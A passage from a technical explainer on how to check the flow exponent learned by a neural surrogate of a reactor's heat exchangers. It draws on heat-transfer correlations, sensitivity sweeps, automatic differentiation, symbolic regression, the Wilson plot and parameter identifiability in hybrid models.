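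| Range of Re | Taler and Taler, tabulated values | Gnielinski | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000–10,000 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| 10,000–30,000 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100,000–1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 (data end at 221,000) |

The three agree fairly well in fast flow but badly in slow flow, where they differ on whether the exponent is above or below 0.8. Notter and Sleicher's formula, the alternative in SAM, is closer to Taler and Taler's, with a local exponent of 0.78 at a Reynolds number of 10,000. The measurements of Meyer and colleagues support the steeper slopes, and they are the best evidence here because they were made in water and have known uncertainties. Still, a careful user would put the exponent for water in a smooth pipe at a Reynolds number of 10,000 between 0.78 and 0.90, a range that includes both 0.8 and 0.87.

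For water at 50 °C and a Reynolds number of 17,000, Gnielinski's formula gives an exponent of 0.87. The surrogate's exponent can therefore be right for real water even if it is wrong for the simulator. But if the exponent came from the SAM round of training, its agreement with real water would be a coincidence.

### The flows in the reactor facility

Whether a pipe correlation is a suitable reference also depends on the flow rates. In the worked example of a 19 mm pipe with water at 50 °C, 0.15 kg/s gave a Reynolds number of about 18,200. At the same diameter and temperature, the Reynolds number is proportional to the flow rate, so flows of 0.01 to 0.14 kg/s give about 1,200 to 17,000. The usual lower limit of 10,000 corresponds to about 0.08 kg/s, so more than half of the flow range is below it.

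That limit depends strongly on temperature. At 20 °C the water is almost twice as viscous as at 50 °C, and even 0.14 kg/s gives a Reynolds number of only about 9,400. At 90 °C the same flow gives about 30,000. A run can therefore enter or leave the range of validity without any change in pump speed. At 50 °C the lowest flows are laminar, so the formula doesn't apply to them at all.

The exponent of 0.87, though, is for the heat exchangers, not the pipes. In the SAM model, their Reynolds number is about 6,300 at 0.14 kg/s, which is already below the usual limit.

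The Reynolds number could be lower still in a real exchanger. *Experiments and Correlations for Single-Phase Convective Heat Transfer* (Mutumba, Coletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a 12-plate brazed exchanger in which water flows through six parallel channels, each with a cross-section of 1.55 cm² and a hydraulic diameter (the equivalent of a pipe's diameter) of 4.34 mm. A flow of 0.14 kg/s at 50 °C would give a Reynolds number of about 1,200 in those channels. If the exchangers in the reactor facility are of similar size, their Reynolds numbers stay well below any range recommended for the Dittus-Boelter relation.

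### Exponents for plate exchangers

Flow in a smooth pipe at a Reynolds number of 1,200 would be laminar, with an exponent near zero. In a plate exchanger, the plates have corrugations, usually in a chevron pattern, that stir the water and make it turbulent at much lower speeds. Mutumba and colleagues note that correlations for plate exchangers mostly keep the form of the Dittus-Boelter relation, with different coefficients and exponents.

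The documentation of ht, a Python library for heat-transfer calculations, collects several of these correlations in *Convection to Plate Heat Exchangers (single-phase)*. Two of them have exponents that depend on the chevron angle, measured from the direction of flow:

- Khan and colleagues' correlation has an exponent of 0.74 at 30° and 0.84 at 60°. It covers Reynolds numbers from 500 to 2,500 and Prandtl numbers from 3.5 to 6, which suits warm water at low flow.
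- Muley and Manglik's has 0.70 at 30° and 0.78 at 60°, for Reynolds numbers above 1,000. Muley and Manglik (1999), in *Experimental study of turbulent flow heat transfer and pressure drop*, had measured water between plates at both angles, and in a mixed arrangement.

A third correlation in the collection, by Martin, relates heat transfer to friction, with Nu proportional to (f Re²)^0.374. The exponent on Re would be 0.75 if f were constant, but f falls as Re rises, so the exponent must be lower. For example, it is 0.67 if f falls as Re^−0.2.

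The value of 0.87 is above all of these. It suits water in a smooth pipe but looks too high for water between chevron plates, although it is only 0.03 above the top of Khan and colleagues' range.

These references are far from exact. Mutumba and colleagues report that correlations for brazed-plate exchangers still do not agree, partly because manufacturers seldom publish their plate geometry. Brazing also adds contact points between the plates that disturb the flow, and most of the published work is on exchangers with gaskets. Yang and colleagues based a general correlation on data from 22 exchangers, but it still needed a band of ±50% to include 95% of the data.

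Researchers also define the hydraulic diameter differently. Some use twice the gap between the plates, and others divide that by the factor by which the corrugations enlarge the surface. Changing the definition multiplies Re and Nu by constants, which changes the correlation's coefficient but not its exponent. Published exponents are therefore easier to compare than published coefficients.

### A procedure for choosing the reference

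1. Decide whether the claim is about the simulator or the plant. If the surrogate learned only from simulated data, compare it with the generator law first, and treat any comparison with measurements as a test of the simulator as well.
2. For the simulator, read the correlation and its switching rules from the input files. Calculate the local exponent at the flows and temperatures in the training data, since the simulator may have changed formula within that range.
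3. For the plant, calculate the Reynolds and Prandtl numbers in each component separately. Then look for correlations that researchers fitted to the same geometry and a similar fluid, and check that their measurements cover those numbers. The stated range of validity isn't enough.
4. Calculate local exponents from at least two correlations with independent data. The spread between them is a rough minimum for the uncertainty of the reference.
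5. Write down the reference exponent and its uncertainty before looking at the surrogate's. With published exponents for water running from about 0.67 to more than 1, someone who starts from the surrogate's value will nearly always find a law that it matches.

For the exchangers in the reactor study, the second step gives 0.8, or slightly less when the metal plates are included. The third and fourth steps give roughly 0.7 to 0.84, depending mainly on the chevron angle, which the designers would have to look up.

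## Measuring the exponent from the model's predictions

Measuring the slope of the response to flow works for any surrogate, even one with no exponent among its parameters, and does not require knowledge of its internals. The slope gives the sensitivity to flow that a controller or operator relies on.

### Sweeping one input

The simplest measurement is a sweep:

1. Choose an operating point well inside the training data and a range of flows around it.
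2. Run the surrogate at flows spaced by equal ratios, such as 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14 kg/s, with all other inputs fixed. If it forecasts temperatures over time, let each run settle.
3. Convert the predicted temperatures to h, unless the surrogate outputs h itself.
4. For each pair of neighbouring flows, divide the change in ln h by the change in ln flow.

For the heated pipe of the first section, solving the energy balance for h gives

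$$h = \frac{\dot m c_p}{PL}\,\ln\frac{T_w - T_{in}}{T_w - T_{out}}$$

Suppose a surrogate predicts an outlet temperature of 49.37 °C at 0.15 kg/s and 48.46 °C at 0.30 kg/s. The formula converts these to heat-transfer coefficients of about 3,320 and 5,780 W/m²K, which give an exponent of 0.80. This conversion is essential because the water's temperature rise drops from 9.37 to 8.46 °C, and the same calculation on those rises would give an exponent of −0.15.

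Prediction errors also change the exponent more when the two flows are close together. If the second prediction is 0.1 °C too high, the exponent becomes 0.82, but if the second flow is only 10% above the first, the same error raises it to 0.96. Wider spacing reduces the effect of such errors but hides any change of slope between the two flows, so it is worth trying several spacings.

In a heat exchanger, a sweep usually gives the overall conductance, and changing one flow affects only one of the two water films. The measured exponent is the film's exponent multiplied by the film's share of the total resistance. If the two films have equal resistance and the metal has none, a true exponent of 0.8 appears as 0.40, and the reactor surrogate's 0.87 would appear as about 0.44. Comparing the result with 0.8 requires raising both flows together or calculating the shares of resistance.

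### Variables that change with the flow

Fixing the other inputs doesn't fix everything in the pipe. At constant heater power, faster water stays cooler, and cooler water is more viscous. In the Dittus-Boelter relation, h varies as the −0.4 power of viscosity, because viscosity lowers Re and raises Pr. Suppose that doubling the flow goes with 25% higher viscosity, which for water means cooling from 50 to about 38 °C. Then h rises by a factor of

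$$2^{0.8} \times 1.25^{-0.4} = 1.741 \times 0.915 = 1.59$$

and the apparent exponent is ln 1.59/ln 2, or about 0.67. The true exponent is still 0.8. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: a slope absorbs the effect of a second variable that moves with the first. In general,

$$\beta_{\text{apparent}} = \beta_{\text{flow}} + \beta_{\text{viscosity}}\,\frac{\Delta \ln \mu}{\Delta \ln \dot m}$$

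where μ is the viscosity. In the example this is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.32. (Water's thermal conductivity also falls slightly as it cools, which would lower the apparent exponent to about 0.65.)

If the water temperature is one of the surrogate's inputs, the analyst can keep it constant during the sweep. If the surrogate predicts the temperature, the analyst can adjust the inlet temperature or the heater power until the average water temperature is the same at every flow, or calculate Re and Pr from the predicted temperatures and use them in place of the mass flow.

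If flow and temperature moved together in the training data, a surrogate with no information about temperature may have learned an exponent of 0.67, and no sweep can correct that. Including temperature as an input doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sweep at constant temperature then tests the model on combinations of flow and temperature that were not in the training data. A scatter plot of flow against temperature in the training data shows whether the two moved together.

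This bias probably doesn't explain the reactor surrogate's 0.87. Its exchanger formula leaves out temperature, but faster water in the loops should tend to be cooler and therefore more viscous, which lowers the exponent. Viscosity would have to fall by about 11% with each doubling of the flow to raise the exponent from 0.8 to 0.87.

### Differentiating the network

A sweep approximates the local exponent, also called the log-gradient, by a finite difference. For a neural network, automatic differentiation can calculate the exact derivative of the prediction y with respect to the input x by applying the chain rule to every operation in the program. Multiplying this derivative by x/y gives the local exponent. Software for training networks already includes automatic differentiation.

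One backward pass through the network gives the exponents for all inputs at one operating point, so covering thousands of points takes little compute. This is the better method when the surrogate has many inputs and its code is available. A sweep is the only option if users can run the model but not access its code.

Most networks rescale their inputs first, and the derivative must include the rescaling. If the network receives (x − m)/s in place of x, its raw derivative is s times too large. If the network predicts ln y, the division by y is unnecessary.

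The derivative is exact for the network, but the network's slope may differ from that of the law it approximates. This is a particular problem with ReLU networks, a common type that builds its output from linear pieces. Suppose a single piece matches y = x^0.8 at x = 1 and x = 2. Between these points its value stays within about 1% of the law, but its local exponent climbs from 0.74 to 0.85. If the next piece covers x = 2 to 4, the exponent drops back to 0.74 at the joint and starts climbing again. A sweep from x = 1 to x = 2 still gives exactly 0.8. A real network has many more pieces and the jumps are usually smaller, but a log-gradient at a single point is still unreliable. Averaging over many nearby points helps, as does training with a smooth activation function.

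### The curve before the number

Plotting the surrogate's local exponent over the whole range of flows, on the same axes as the reference law's, shows whether it is reasonable to quote a single exponent. A single number describes the surrogate well if its curve is flat, but otherwise the average depends mostly on where the sweep began and ended.

The heater chamber in the reactor study is a possible example. If SAM ran with its default settings there, h may be constant below a Reynolds number of about 2,500 and follow the 0.8 power above it. Even if a surrogate reproduced this perfectly, a sweep from 1,250 to 5,000 would give an average exponent of 0.4, which is wrong everywhere in the range. A plot of the local exponent would show zero below the transition and 0.8 above it.

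The exponent for the friction factor also depends on the type of flow. Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff (2024) point out in *Similarity Learning with neural networks* that the friction factor is proportional to 1/Re in laminar flow, while Blasius's exponent of −0.25 applies only to turbulent flow.

Software can look for such changes automatically. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) describe a system in which a large language model plans the analysis and conventional numerical routines carry it out. The system fits a smooth statistical model to the data, calculates the gradient in logarithmic coordinates at each point, and groups points whose gradients have similar directions. They tested it on 1,200 pipe-friction points generated from a laminar formula below a Reynolds number of 3,000 and a rough-pipe formula above it. The system split the data close to 3,000 and found that friction depended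 on the Reynolds number below the split and mainly on relative roughness above it. They caution that a smooth model can't reproduce the jump between formulas exactly, so its gradients are unreliable there. A surrogate of SAM could have the same problem wherever SAM changes correlation.

### Ratios of exponents from noisy Dittus-Boelter data

An early demonstration of the gradient method used the Dittus-Boelter relation itself. Barletta, Trezza and Chiavazzo (2024), in *Learning effective good variables from physical data*, calculated 8,000 Nusselt numbers for 16 real liquids at random speeds and pipe diameters, then multiplied each by a random factor to imitate measurement noise of 10%. They trained a ReLU network to predict Nu from four quantities: speed u, diameter d, kinematic viscosity ν and thermal diffusivity κ. In these variables, the relation is

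$$Nu = 0.023\,(ud)^{0.8}\,(\nu\kappa)^{-0.4}$$

The network had an R² of 0.964 on test data. Barletta and colleagues then calculated its gradient at 20 random points and searched for groups of two or three variables whose product, with suitable exponents, determines Nu. They found all ten possible groups. The exponents were off by up to 6.0% for pairs and 16.7% for triplets.

None of these exponents is the correlation's 0.8, because the method finds only which combinations of variables leave Nu unchanged. For speed and viscosity, it finds numbers a and b such that Nu stays the same whenever u^a ν^b does. The pair (0.8, −0.4) works, but so do (2, −1) and (−2, 1), since any nonzero power of a constant product is also constant. The data therefore fix only the ratio of a to b. To choose one pair, Barletta and colleagues required a² + b² = 1, which turns the true values into 0.89 and −0.45. The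 network gave 0.90 and −0.44. This constraint leaves the overall sign arbitrary, which is why the method could return −0.67 and −0.73 for speed and diameter although Nu rises with both.

They also scaled the gradient of Nu to unit length, which discards its magnitude and therefore the exponent of 0.8. Data from a law with Nu proportional to Re^0.4 Pr^0.2 would have produced the same table of exponents. The log-gradient of the same network with respect to u would have given the missing exponent directly.

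The worst error, 16.7%, rises above 20% if the estimates are rescaled so that the exponent on speed is 0.8. In the group of speed, viscosity and diffusivity, the estimates were 0.88, −0.34 and −0.35. Rescaling changes the exponents on viscosity and diffusivity to about −0.31 and −0.32, instead of the correct −0.4. One likely reason for the error is that the data contain 8,000 different speeds but only 16 combinations of viscosity and diffusivity, one for each liquid.

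### Groups that the formula does not contain

Barletta and colleagues repeated the test with Gnielinski's formula, treating the friction factor f as a fifth input with random values between 0.02 and 0.09. In that formula, only one pair of variables, speed and diameter, has an exact invariance. The method found it, but also accepted eight of the other nine pairs, two of which were trivial because one exponent was close to zero. Barletta and colleagues call the extra pairs local invariances.

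Such pairs turn up because the local exponents of a smooth formula often change slowly. The ratio of the local exponents of u and f determines how much f must fall to keep Nu the same when u rises by 1%. If that ratio is nearly constant, a power-law product of u and f describes the trade-off well. At the average inputs in this dataset, Gnielinski's formula has local exponents of 1.02 for u and 0.63 for f, a ratio of 0.62. The network's ratio is 0.63, so it matched the formula's behaviour even though u and f don't appear in the formula as a power-law product. Finding a tidy group is therefore weak evidence that the underlying law is a power law.

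The speed exponent of 1.02 is higher than the 0.86 given by the smooth-pipe version of Gnielinski's formula at the same Reynolds number (about 50,000) and Prandtl number (6.7). In a real smooth pipe, the friction factor f falls as the flow rises, which reduces the exponent. When a surrogate takes f as a separate input, f stays constant during a sweep. Both values are correct, but only 0.86 predicts the effect of increasing the pump speed.

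### Exponents that depend on a convention

Other methods build the search for exponents into a network. Sanfins and colleagues tested one such network, Barenet, on friction measurements that Nikuradse made in the 1930s in pipes roughened with sand grains of known size r. The friction factor f depends on both the Reynolds number Re and r/D, where D is the pipe diameter, but Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that the measurements fall onto a single curve when f Re^(1/4) is plotted against (r/D) Re^(3/4). Ordinary dimensional analysis can't supply these exponents. Barenet estimates them from the data, and Sanfins and colleagues report that it approximates Goldenfeld's result. Watanabe, Ishii and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven discovery of self-similarity using neural networks*, also put power-law products into a network and read the exponents from its trained parameters. They tested it on simulated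 and real impacts of a solid sphere on a viscoelastic board.

Exponents from such a collapse onto one curve need care because they aren't unique. If f Re^(1/4) is a function of z, it is also a function of any power of z. For Nikuradse's data, for instance, AI Buckingham returned Re^(3/5) (r/D)^(4/5), which is z^(4/5). The 1/4 can change too. Multiplying f Re^(1/4) by z^(−1/3) gives f (r/D)^(−1/3), which is also a function of z alone, but with no Reynolds number in the factor multiplying f. Cheng and colleagues avoided this second ambiguity by instructing their system to keep r/D out of that factor.

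AI Buckingham's result for thermal convection is easier to misread. When a fluid layer is hot below and cold above, the Rayleigh number, Ra, compares buoyancy with the viscosity and heat diffusion that oppose it:

$$Ra = \frac{g\,\alpha\,\Delta T\,H^3}{\nu\,\kappa}$$

where g is gravity, α the thermal expansion coefficient, ΔT the temperature difference and H the depth of the layer. From 182 measurements, the system concluded that Nu depends on one group, Ra^(1/3). There is also a classical law for turbulent convection in which Nu is proportional to Ra^(1/3), so a reader could easily think that AI Buckingham had discovered it.

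It hadn't. The system chooses groups by their mutual information with Nu, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, so Ra, Ra^(1/3) and 1/Ra all score equally. The 1/3 comes from how Cheng and colleagues present the result. They divide all exponents in a group by the largest, which for the Rayleigh number is the 3 on depth. Their supplement gives the fitted coefficients, from which the steps can be reconstructed:

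| Quantity | Fitted exponent | After rounding | Divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth H | 0.72 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Temperature difference ΔT | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Thermal expansion α | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Gravity g | 0.24 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Viscosity ν | −0.20 | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| Thermal diffusivity κ | −0.28 | −1/4 | −1/3 |

The fit was therefore closer to Ra^(1/4). That exponent has no physical meaning either, since any other power would have scored the same. Cheng and colleagues state in the supplement that the 1/3 "does not imply a heat-transfer law", but the main text omits this warning.

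The two 1/3s are nevertheless related. In the classical argument, the heat flow through a strongly turbulent layer doesn't depend on the layer's depth, H. Nu is then proportional to H, and since Ra contains H³, Nu is proportional to Ra^(1/3). Dividing by the largest exponent also sets the power of H to one, but by convention rather than from a physical assumption. If Nu grew as Ra^0.3, the system would still give Ra^(1/3).

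The result also depends on how the exponents are rounded. For this case, Cheng and colleagues allowed fractions with denominators up to 4, whereas their default limit is 5. By the rule they describe, the default would have rounded the viscosity exponent to −1/5, and the result would not have been a Rayleigh number. The unrounded group is close to Ra^0.24 Pr^0.04, so the rounding removed a weak dependence on the Prandtl number.

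AI Buckingham also has a built-in library of 251 known dimensionless relations. It uses the library only after the numerical search, so the library can't change the fitted exponents. But the language model always receives the five most similar entries when it interprets a result, even if none is a close match. Any link it draws to a famous law is therefore not independent evidence.

If data in the four variables of Barletta and colleagues followed Dittus-Boelter perfectly, dividing all the exponents by the largest would give ud/(νκ)^(1/2), in which speed has an exponent of 1. To recover the correlation's exponent of 0.8, one would have to go back to the data and measure the slope of ln Nu against the logarithm of this group.

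### Turning the outputs into a formula

Symbolic regression searches through combinations of variables, constants and operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Applied to a surrogate's outputs, it can find structure that a single exponent would miss, such as the constant term in Seban and Shimazaki's liquid-metal correlation. It is most useful when the plot of local exponents isn't flat and the user wants to know the law's form.

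It is easier to apply to one learned component than to a whole surrogate. In *Missing Physics Discovery through Fully Differentiable Finite Element-Based Machine Learning*, Farsi, Bouziani and Ham (2025) used a network for just one unknown, the thermal conductivity of a plate as a function of temperature, and a conventional solver for the heat equation. They trained the network on simulated temperature fields with 2% noise, adjusting it until the solver's temperatures matched. The network never saw a conductivity value. Afterwards they evaluated it at 500 temperatures between 400 and 700 K and ran symbolic regression on the results. The program returned a list of formulas of increasing complexity, and they chose one at the point where further complexity stopped reducing the error much:

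$$k(T) = \left(\frac{884.2}{T}\right)^{0.6547}, \qquad \text{true law:}\quad k(T) = \left(\frac{911.6}{T}\right)^{0.62}$$

The program found the power-law form without having it specified in advance, and the exponent is within 6% of the true value. Because temperature is the network's only input, no omitted variable could bias the result.

Even so, the two formulas differ by only about 1% at either end of the fitted range. Temperature varies by a factor of only 1.75 across that range, so an error of 0.035 in the exponent has little effect. At 900 K, the formula is still off by only about 2%. Its R² against the true law falls from 0.997 in the fitted range to 0.886 beyond 700 K, partly because conductivity varies less at high temperatures.

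Evaluating a network at more points doesn't add information about the physics. Dalpke, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven correlations for thermohydraulic roughness properties*, trained networks on 93 detailed simulations of flow over rough surfaces, then applied them to 4,200 artificial surfaces and used symbolic regression to get a readable formula for the effect of roughness on the flow. They note that their heat-transfer results are limited because every simulation had a Prandtl number of 0.71. The networks therefore couldn't learn a Prandtl-number exponent from the data, and no formula derived from them could recover one.

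A formula can also fit very well and have the wrong exponents. In *An Iterative Scientific Machine Learning Approach for Discovery of Theories Underlying Physical Phenomena*, Zobeiry and Humfeld (2019) tried a blind search on 2,000 values of h for flow across a cylinder. One of them generated the data from a correlation by Churchill and Bernstein, and the other looked for the formula without knowing what the variables meant. The best candidate had a 99.5% correlation with the data, but its units didn't match and it lacked part of the true formula. Its exponent on speed falls from 1 towards 0 as the speed rises, while the exponent in Churchill and Bernstein's correlation rises from 0.5 towards 1, except at very low flows. Plotting the candidate's local exponent beside that of the data would have exposed the error.

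## Reading the exponent from a trainable parameter

Some surrogates have an exponent as a trainable parameter, so anyone with the trained model can read its value without a sweep or a derivative. Almukhametov and colleagues obtained 0.87 this way. However, the parameter may not act as the exponent its name implies, because training adjusts it together with every other parameter and the loss depends only on the temperatures they jointly predict.

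### The Wilson plot

Heat-transfer engineers had a similar problem long before they had neural networks. In an exchanger, they can usually measure only the overall heat-transfer coefficient U, which combines the fluids on both sides with the wall between them. Thermopedia, an online reference work, describes a method that E.E. Wilson published in 1915 for separating out one side. In its example, cold water flows through a tube while steam condenses on the outside. The resistances add, so

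$$\frac{1}{U} = R_0 + \frac{1}{C\,v^{0.8}}$$

where v is the water speed, C is the water-side coefficient at a speed of 1, and R₀ is the resistance of everything else: the steam side, the metal and any deposits. A plot of 1/U against 1/v^0.8 is then a straight line with slope 1/C and intercept R₀.

The method assumes the exponent of 0.8 and also assumes that R₀ stays constant. Without these assumptions, very different combinations fit almost equally well. Suppose that the true exponent is 0.8, that the water film has a resistance of 1.00 (in arbitrary units) at the lowest speed, and that R₀ is 0.50. An engineer measures U at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the lowest speed and fits curves with other exponents through the first and last points:

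| Assumed exponent | Film resistance at lowest speed | R₀ | Largest error in 1/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 0.29 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.3% |

An error of 1.3% is easy to miss, since Almukhametov and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±5% for the reactor facility's flow meters alone. A wider range of speeds helps, because over a tenfold range the curve with an exponent of 1.0 is off by about 4% in the middle.

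Thermopedia adds that roughness and fouling change the exponent itself, so the straight-line formula no longer holds. Engineers can still estimate all the coefficients by nonlinear regression, but they need experiments designed for the purpose. A trainable exponent in a network is harder to determine because the network has many adjustable weights in place of the single unknown R₀.

### Converting α to an exponent on flow

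Equation 7 of the reactor surrogate raises φ + ε to the power α, where φ is the flow and ε a small offset. But φ isn't in kilograms per second. Almukhametov and colleagues mapped the flow rates linearly to the range from 0 to 1, using the facility's operating bounds:

$$\phi = \frac{\dot m - \dot m_{min}}{\dot m_{max} - \dot m_{min}}$$

If the lower bound is zero, this only divides the flow by a constant, which doesn't affect an exponent. Any other lower bound shifts the flow before the model raises it to a power, and the result is no longer a power law in ṁ. Differentiating the logarithm of equation 7 gives the local exponent on the actual mass flow:

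$$\beta(\dot m) = \alpha\,\frac{\dot m}{\dot m - \dot m_{min} + \epsilon\,(\dot m_{max} - \dot m_{min})}$$

The article gives the range of flows as about 0.01 to 0.15 kg/s but doesn't specify the mapping's lower bound or the size of ε. The table shows the local exponent for α = 0.87 in three cases, with an upper bound of 0.15 kg/s. The last column uses a fairly large offset, but an offset of one millionth would have a negligible effect.

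| Flow (kg/s) | Lower bound 0, no offset | Lower bound 0.01, no offset | Lower bound 0, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

A lower bound of zero seems more likely. The test on the real facility began with all the pumps off, so a bound of 0.01 kg/s would have made φ negative at the start. A negative number has no real 0.87th power, so the calculation would have failed unless the code replaced negative values.

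The lower bound could reverse the designers' interpretation. If it is 0.01 kg/s, the heater exponents of 0.69 to 0.76 correspond to 0.77 to 0.84 at 0.10 kg/s, a range that includes SAM's 0.8. The exchangers, at 0.97, would then be the components that depart from the correlation. Checking one line of the preprocessing code would show which bound was used.

### Two films and a missing wall

If only the flow on side 1 changes, equation 8 gives the conductance a local exponent of

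$$\frac{\partial \ln UA}{\partial \ln \phi_1} = \alpha\,\frac{S_2}{S_1 + S_2}$$

with the offset neglected. This is α/2 at equal flows. At 0.07 kg/s on one side and 0.14 on the other (with a lower bound of zero), it is 0.56 for the slower side and 0.31 for the faster one.

The formula also gives both films the same resistance at equal flows. In a real or simulated exchanger, the colder water is more viscous, so its film has a higher resistance. Suppose the cold film accounts for 60% of the total resistance and the true exponent is 0.8. The conductance then has an exponent of 0.48 on the cold flow and 0.32 on the hot flow. Matching the first requires an α of 0.96 in equation 8, and matching the second requires 0.64. The trained α will be a compromise that depends on how much each flow varied in the data. The SAM runs varied the flows in all three loops, so these errors should partly cancel,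 but α may still differ from 0.8.

The omitted metal wall has a more predictable effect. Like the resistance inside the heater rods, it lowers the exponent, which falls to 0.72 if the wall makes up 10% of the total resistance. The wall's share grows with flow because faster flow thins only the fluid films. Doubling both flows raises the share from 10% to 16% and lowers the exponent to 0.67. Either α or some other part of the network has to account for the wall's effect.

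### Where the network can compensate

Equations 7 and 8 are only part of the calculation for an exchanger edge. In the article's equation 6, the conductance is a learned function of the embeddings at both ends and of context that includes the flows on both sides. The model then multiplies the conductance by a temperature difference, which the embeddings represent only implicitly. The conductance therefore has no physical unit, and its size can be interpreted only together with the layers that use it.

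If the learned part of the conductance also varies with flow, its local exponent adds to α. To turn an α of 0.87 into an overall exponent of 0.8, the learned part has to fall by only 7% as both flows rise from 0.05 to 0.14 kg/s. It can easily hide a larger discrepancy too. With α at 0.6, multiplying by a suitable straight-line function of flow, which a neural network can easily learn, reproduces the 0.8 power to within about 1% over the same range.

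The article doesn't make clear whether the learned part receives the flows separately or only through equation 7. Either way, the flows also affect the forecast through the pipe edges and the neural ODE.

Normalisation further weakens the link between α and the forecast. After each round of messages, the surrogate applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of an embedding's components and divides by their spread. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become identical, so growth common to all the components disappears. Some of the growth survives because the surrogate adds the node's old embedding to the messages before normalising. If a message is as large as the old embedding and unrelated to it in direction, its contribution grows with about half the original exponent, 0.44 instead of 0.87. Later layers and the decoder can then amplify or reduce that growth.

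This doesn't prove that the network compensated. It could have learned a factor that doesn't vary with flow, in which case α would be close to the model's actual exponent. The value of α alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### When the data can determine a parameter

A parameter is identifiable if the data can fix it to one value, given the rest of the model. It is non-identifiable if other parts of the model can compensate for a wrong value and keep the predictions accurate. This problem is structural if it remains even with unlimited, noise-free data, and practical if better data would solve it.

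Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, prove that some common ways of combining equations with networks have the structural problem. Their simplest example is a substance X that stimulates its own production and decays at a rate d:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = f(X) - d\,X$$

If a network represents f, no measurements of X can determine d, because doubling d and adding dX to f leaves the right-hand side unchanged. They show that if every equation in a fully measured system contains its own learned function of all the variables, fitting the hybrid is equivalent to fitting a neural ODE with no known physics, so even reasonable-looking known terms contribute no information.

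The exponent in the reactor surrogate multiplies instead of adding, but the algebra is similar. For a learned function g of the flow φ, and any other exponent α′,

$$g(\phi)\,\phi^{\alpha} = \left[g(\phi)\,\phi^{\alpha-\alpha'}\right]\phi^{\alpha'}$$

If the network can learn the function in the brackets as easily as g, the data give no reason to prefer α over α′. If g can't depend on flow, the network can't compensate for a different exponent in this way.

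The surrogate's decoder also has to learn how the internal state corresponds to temperatures. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) analyse a related problem in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, where the equations are known and a network learns the map from their variables to the measurements. Whether the data determine the map and the parameters depends on the model, and they give a method for checking this.

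Restricting the network can make a parameter identifiable again. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) point out that requiring f to level off at high X in the decay example leaves only the true value of d, because any other value would add a multiple of X to f and keep it from levelling off. They also simulated a version with two substances that stimulate each other. With measurements of both, the decay rate was almost as well determined with a network as with the correct formula and unknown coefficients. With sparse measurements of only one, it was poorly determined in either case.

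Environmental scientists use the term equifinality when several explanations are equally good. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives the example of evapotranspiration, the water that reaches the air from plants, soil and wet leaves. A network trained only on the total can divide it among the three sources in different ways. Measurements from an industrial heat exchanger with sensors only in the pipes have the same weakness as the Wilson plot, since they constrain the total thermal resistance much better than its parts.

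### A temperature sensitivity that came out too high

Cohrs and colleagues tested compensation on a parameter that closely resembles a flow exponent. Ecologists describe how respiration, the carbon dioxide released by plants and soil organisms, rises with temperature T by

$$R = R_b(X)\; Q_{10}^{(T-T_{ref})/10}$$

Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration rises for each 10 °C of warming, T_ref is a reference temperature, and R_b is the base respiration, which depends on other conditions X such as the season. A common hybrid approach represents R_b with a neural network and trains Q₁₀ along with the network's weights.

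*Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning* (Cohrs, Varando and colleagues, 2024) trained the hybrid on artificial respiration data, generated from temperatures recorded at a site in Austria with Q₁₀ set to 1.5. It used 100 datasets at each of several sample sizes. When the network for R_b received only seasonal inputs, the estimates of Q₁₀ approached 1.5 as the datasets grew. When it also received temperature, they averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size. With a Q₁₀ of 2.2, the model's temperature term raises respiration by 120% for 10 °C of warming instead of 50%, and the network for R_b has to cancel the difference.

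The algebra allows any positive value of Q₁₀ in the second case, but the estimates stayed in a limited range. Cohrs and colleagues attribute this to the starting value, the first steps of training and the network's built-in tendencies, and they warn that someone could mistake the range for a real result. More data hardly narrowed the range. The reactor surrogate's exponent could likewise come out near 0.87 in several runs even if the data didn't determine it.

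Even when temperature was not an input to the network, the training method could bias Q₁₀. Dropout, which randomly disables connections during training to prevent overfitting, made the hybrid substantially overestimate Q₁₀ on small datasets. Dropout discourages the network from fitting R_b closely, and a parameter outside the network can absorb some of the variation the network leaves unexplained. The reactor surrogate also uses dropout in its message-passing layers.

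Cohrs and colleagues' remedy, double machine learning, estimates Q₁₀ before training the rest of the hybrid:

1. Take logarithms, so that ln Q₁₀ becomes the slope of log respiration against T/10.
2. Train one model to predict log respiration from the seasonal inputs, and another to predict temperature from the same inputs.
3. Subtract both predictions from the data. What remains is the variation that the season doesn't explain.
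4. Fit a line to the remaining log respiration against the remaining temperature. Its slope gives Q₁₀.
5. Fix Q₁₀ and train a network for R_b, which can now safely use temperature as an input.

They fitted the models in step 2 and the line in step 4 on different parts of the data to keep overfitting from distorting the slope. The estimates approached 1.5 faster than with joint training, and dropout had little effect on them. On real measurements, where nobody knows the true value, joint training gave an average of about 1.3 without temperature as a network input and 2.8 with it. Double machine learning gave 1.41, matching an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1.

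The procedure still assumes that the analyst has included every condition that affects both temperature and respiration. For an exchanger, the equivalent would be to estimate the exponent from the parts of ln UA and ln flow that water temperature doesn't explain, then hold it fixed while training the rest of the surrogate. This requires data in which flow varies independently of temperature.

### Rivers simulated with the wrong structure

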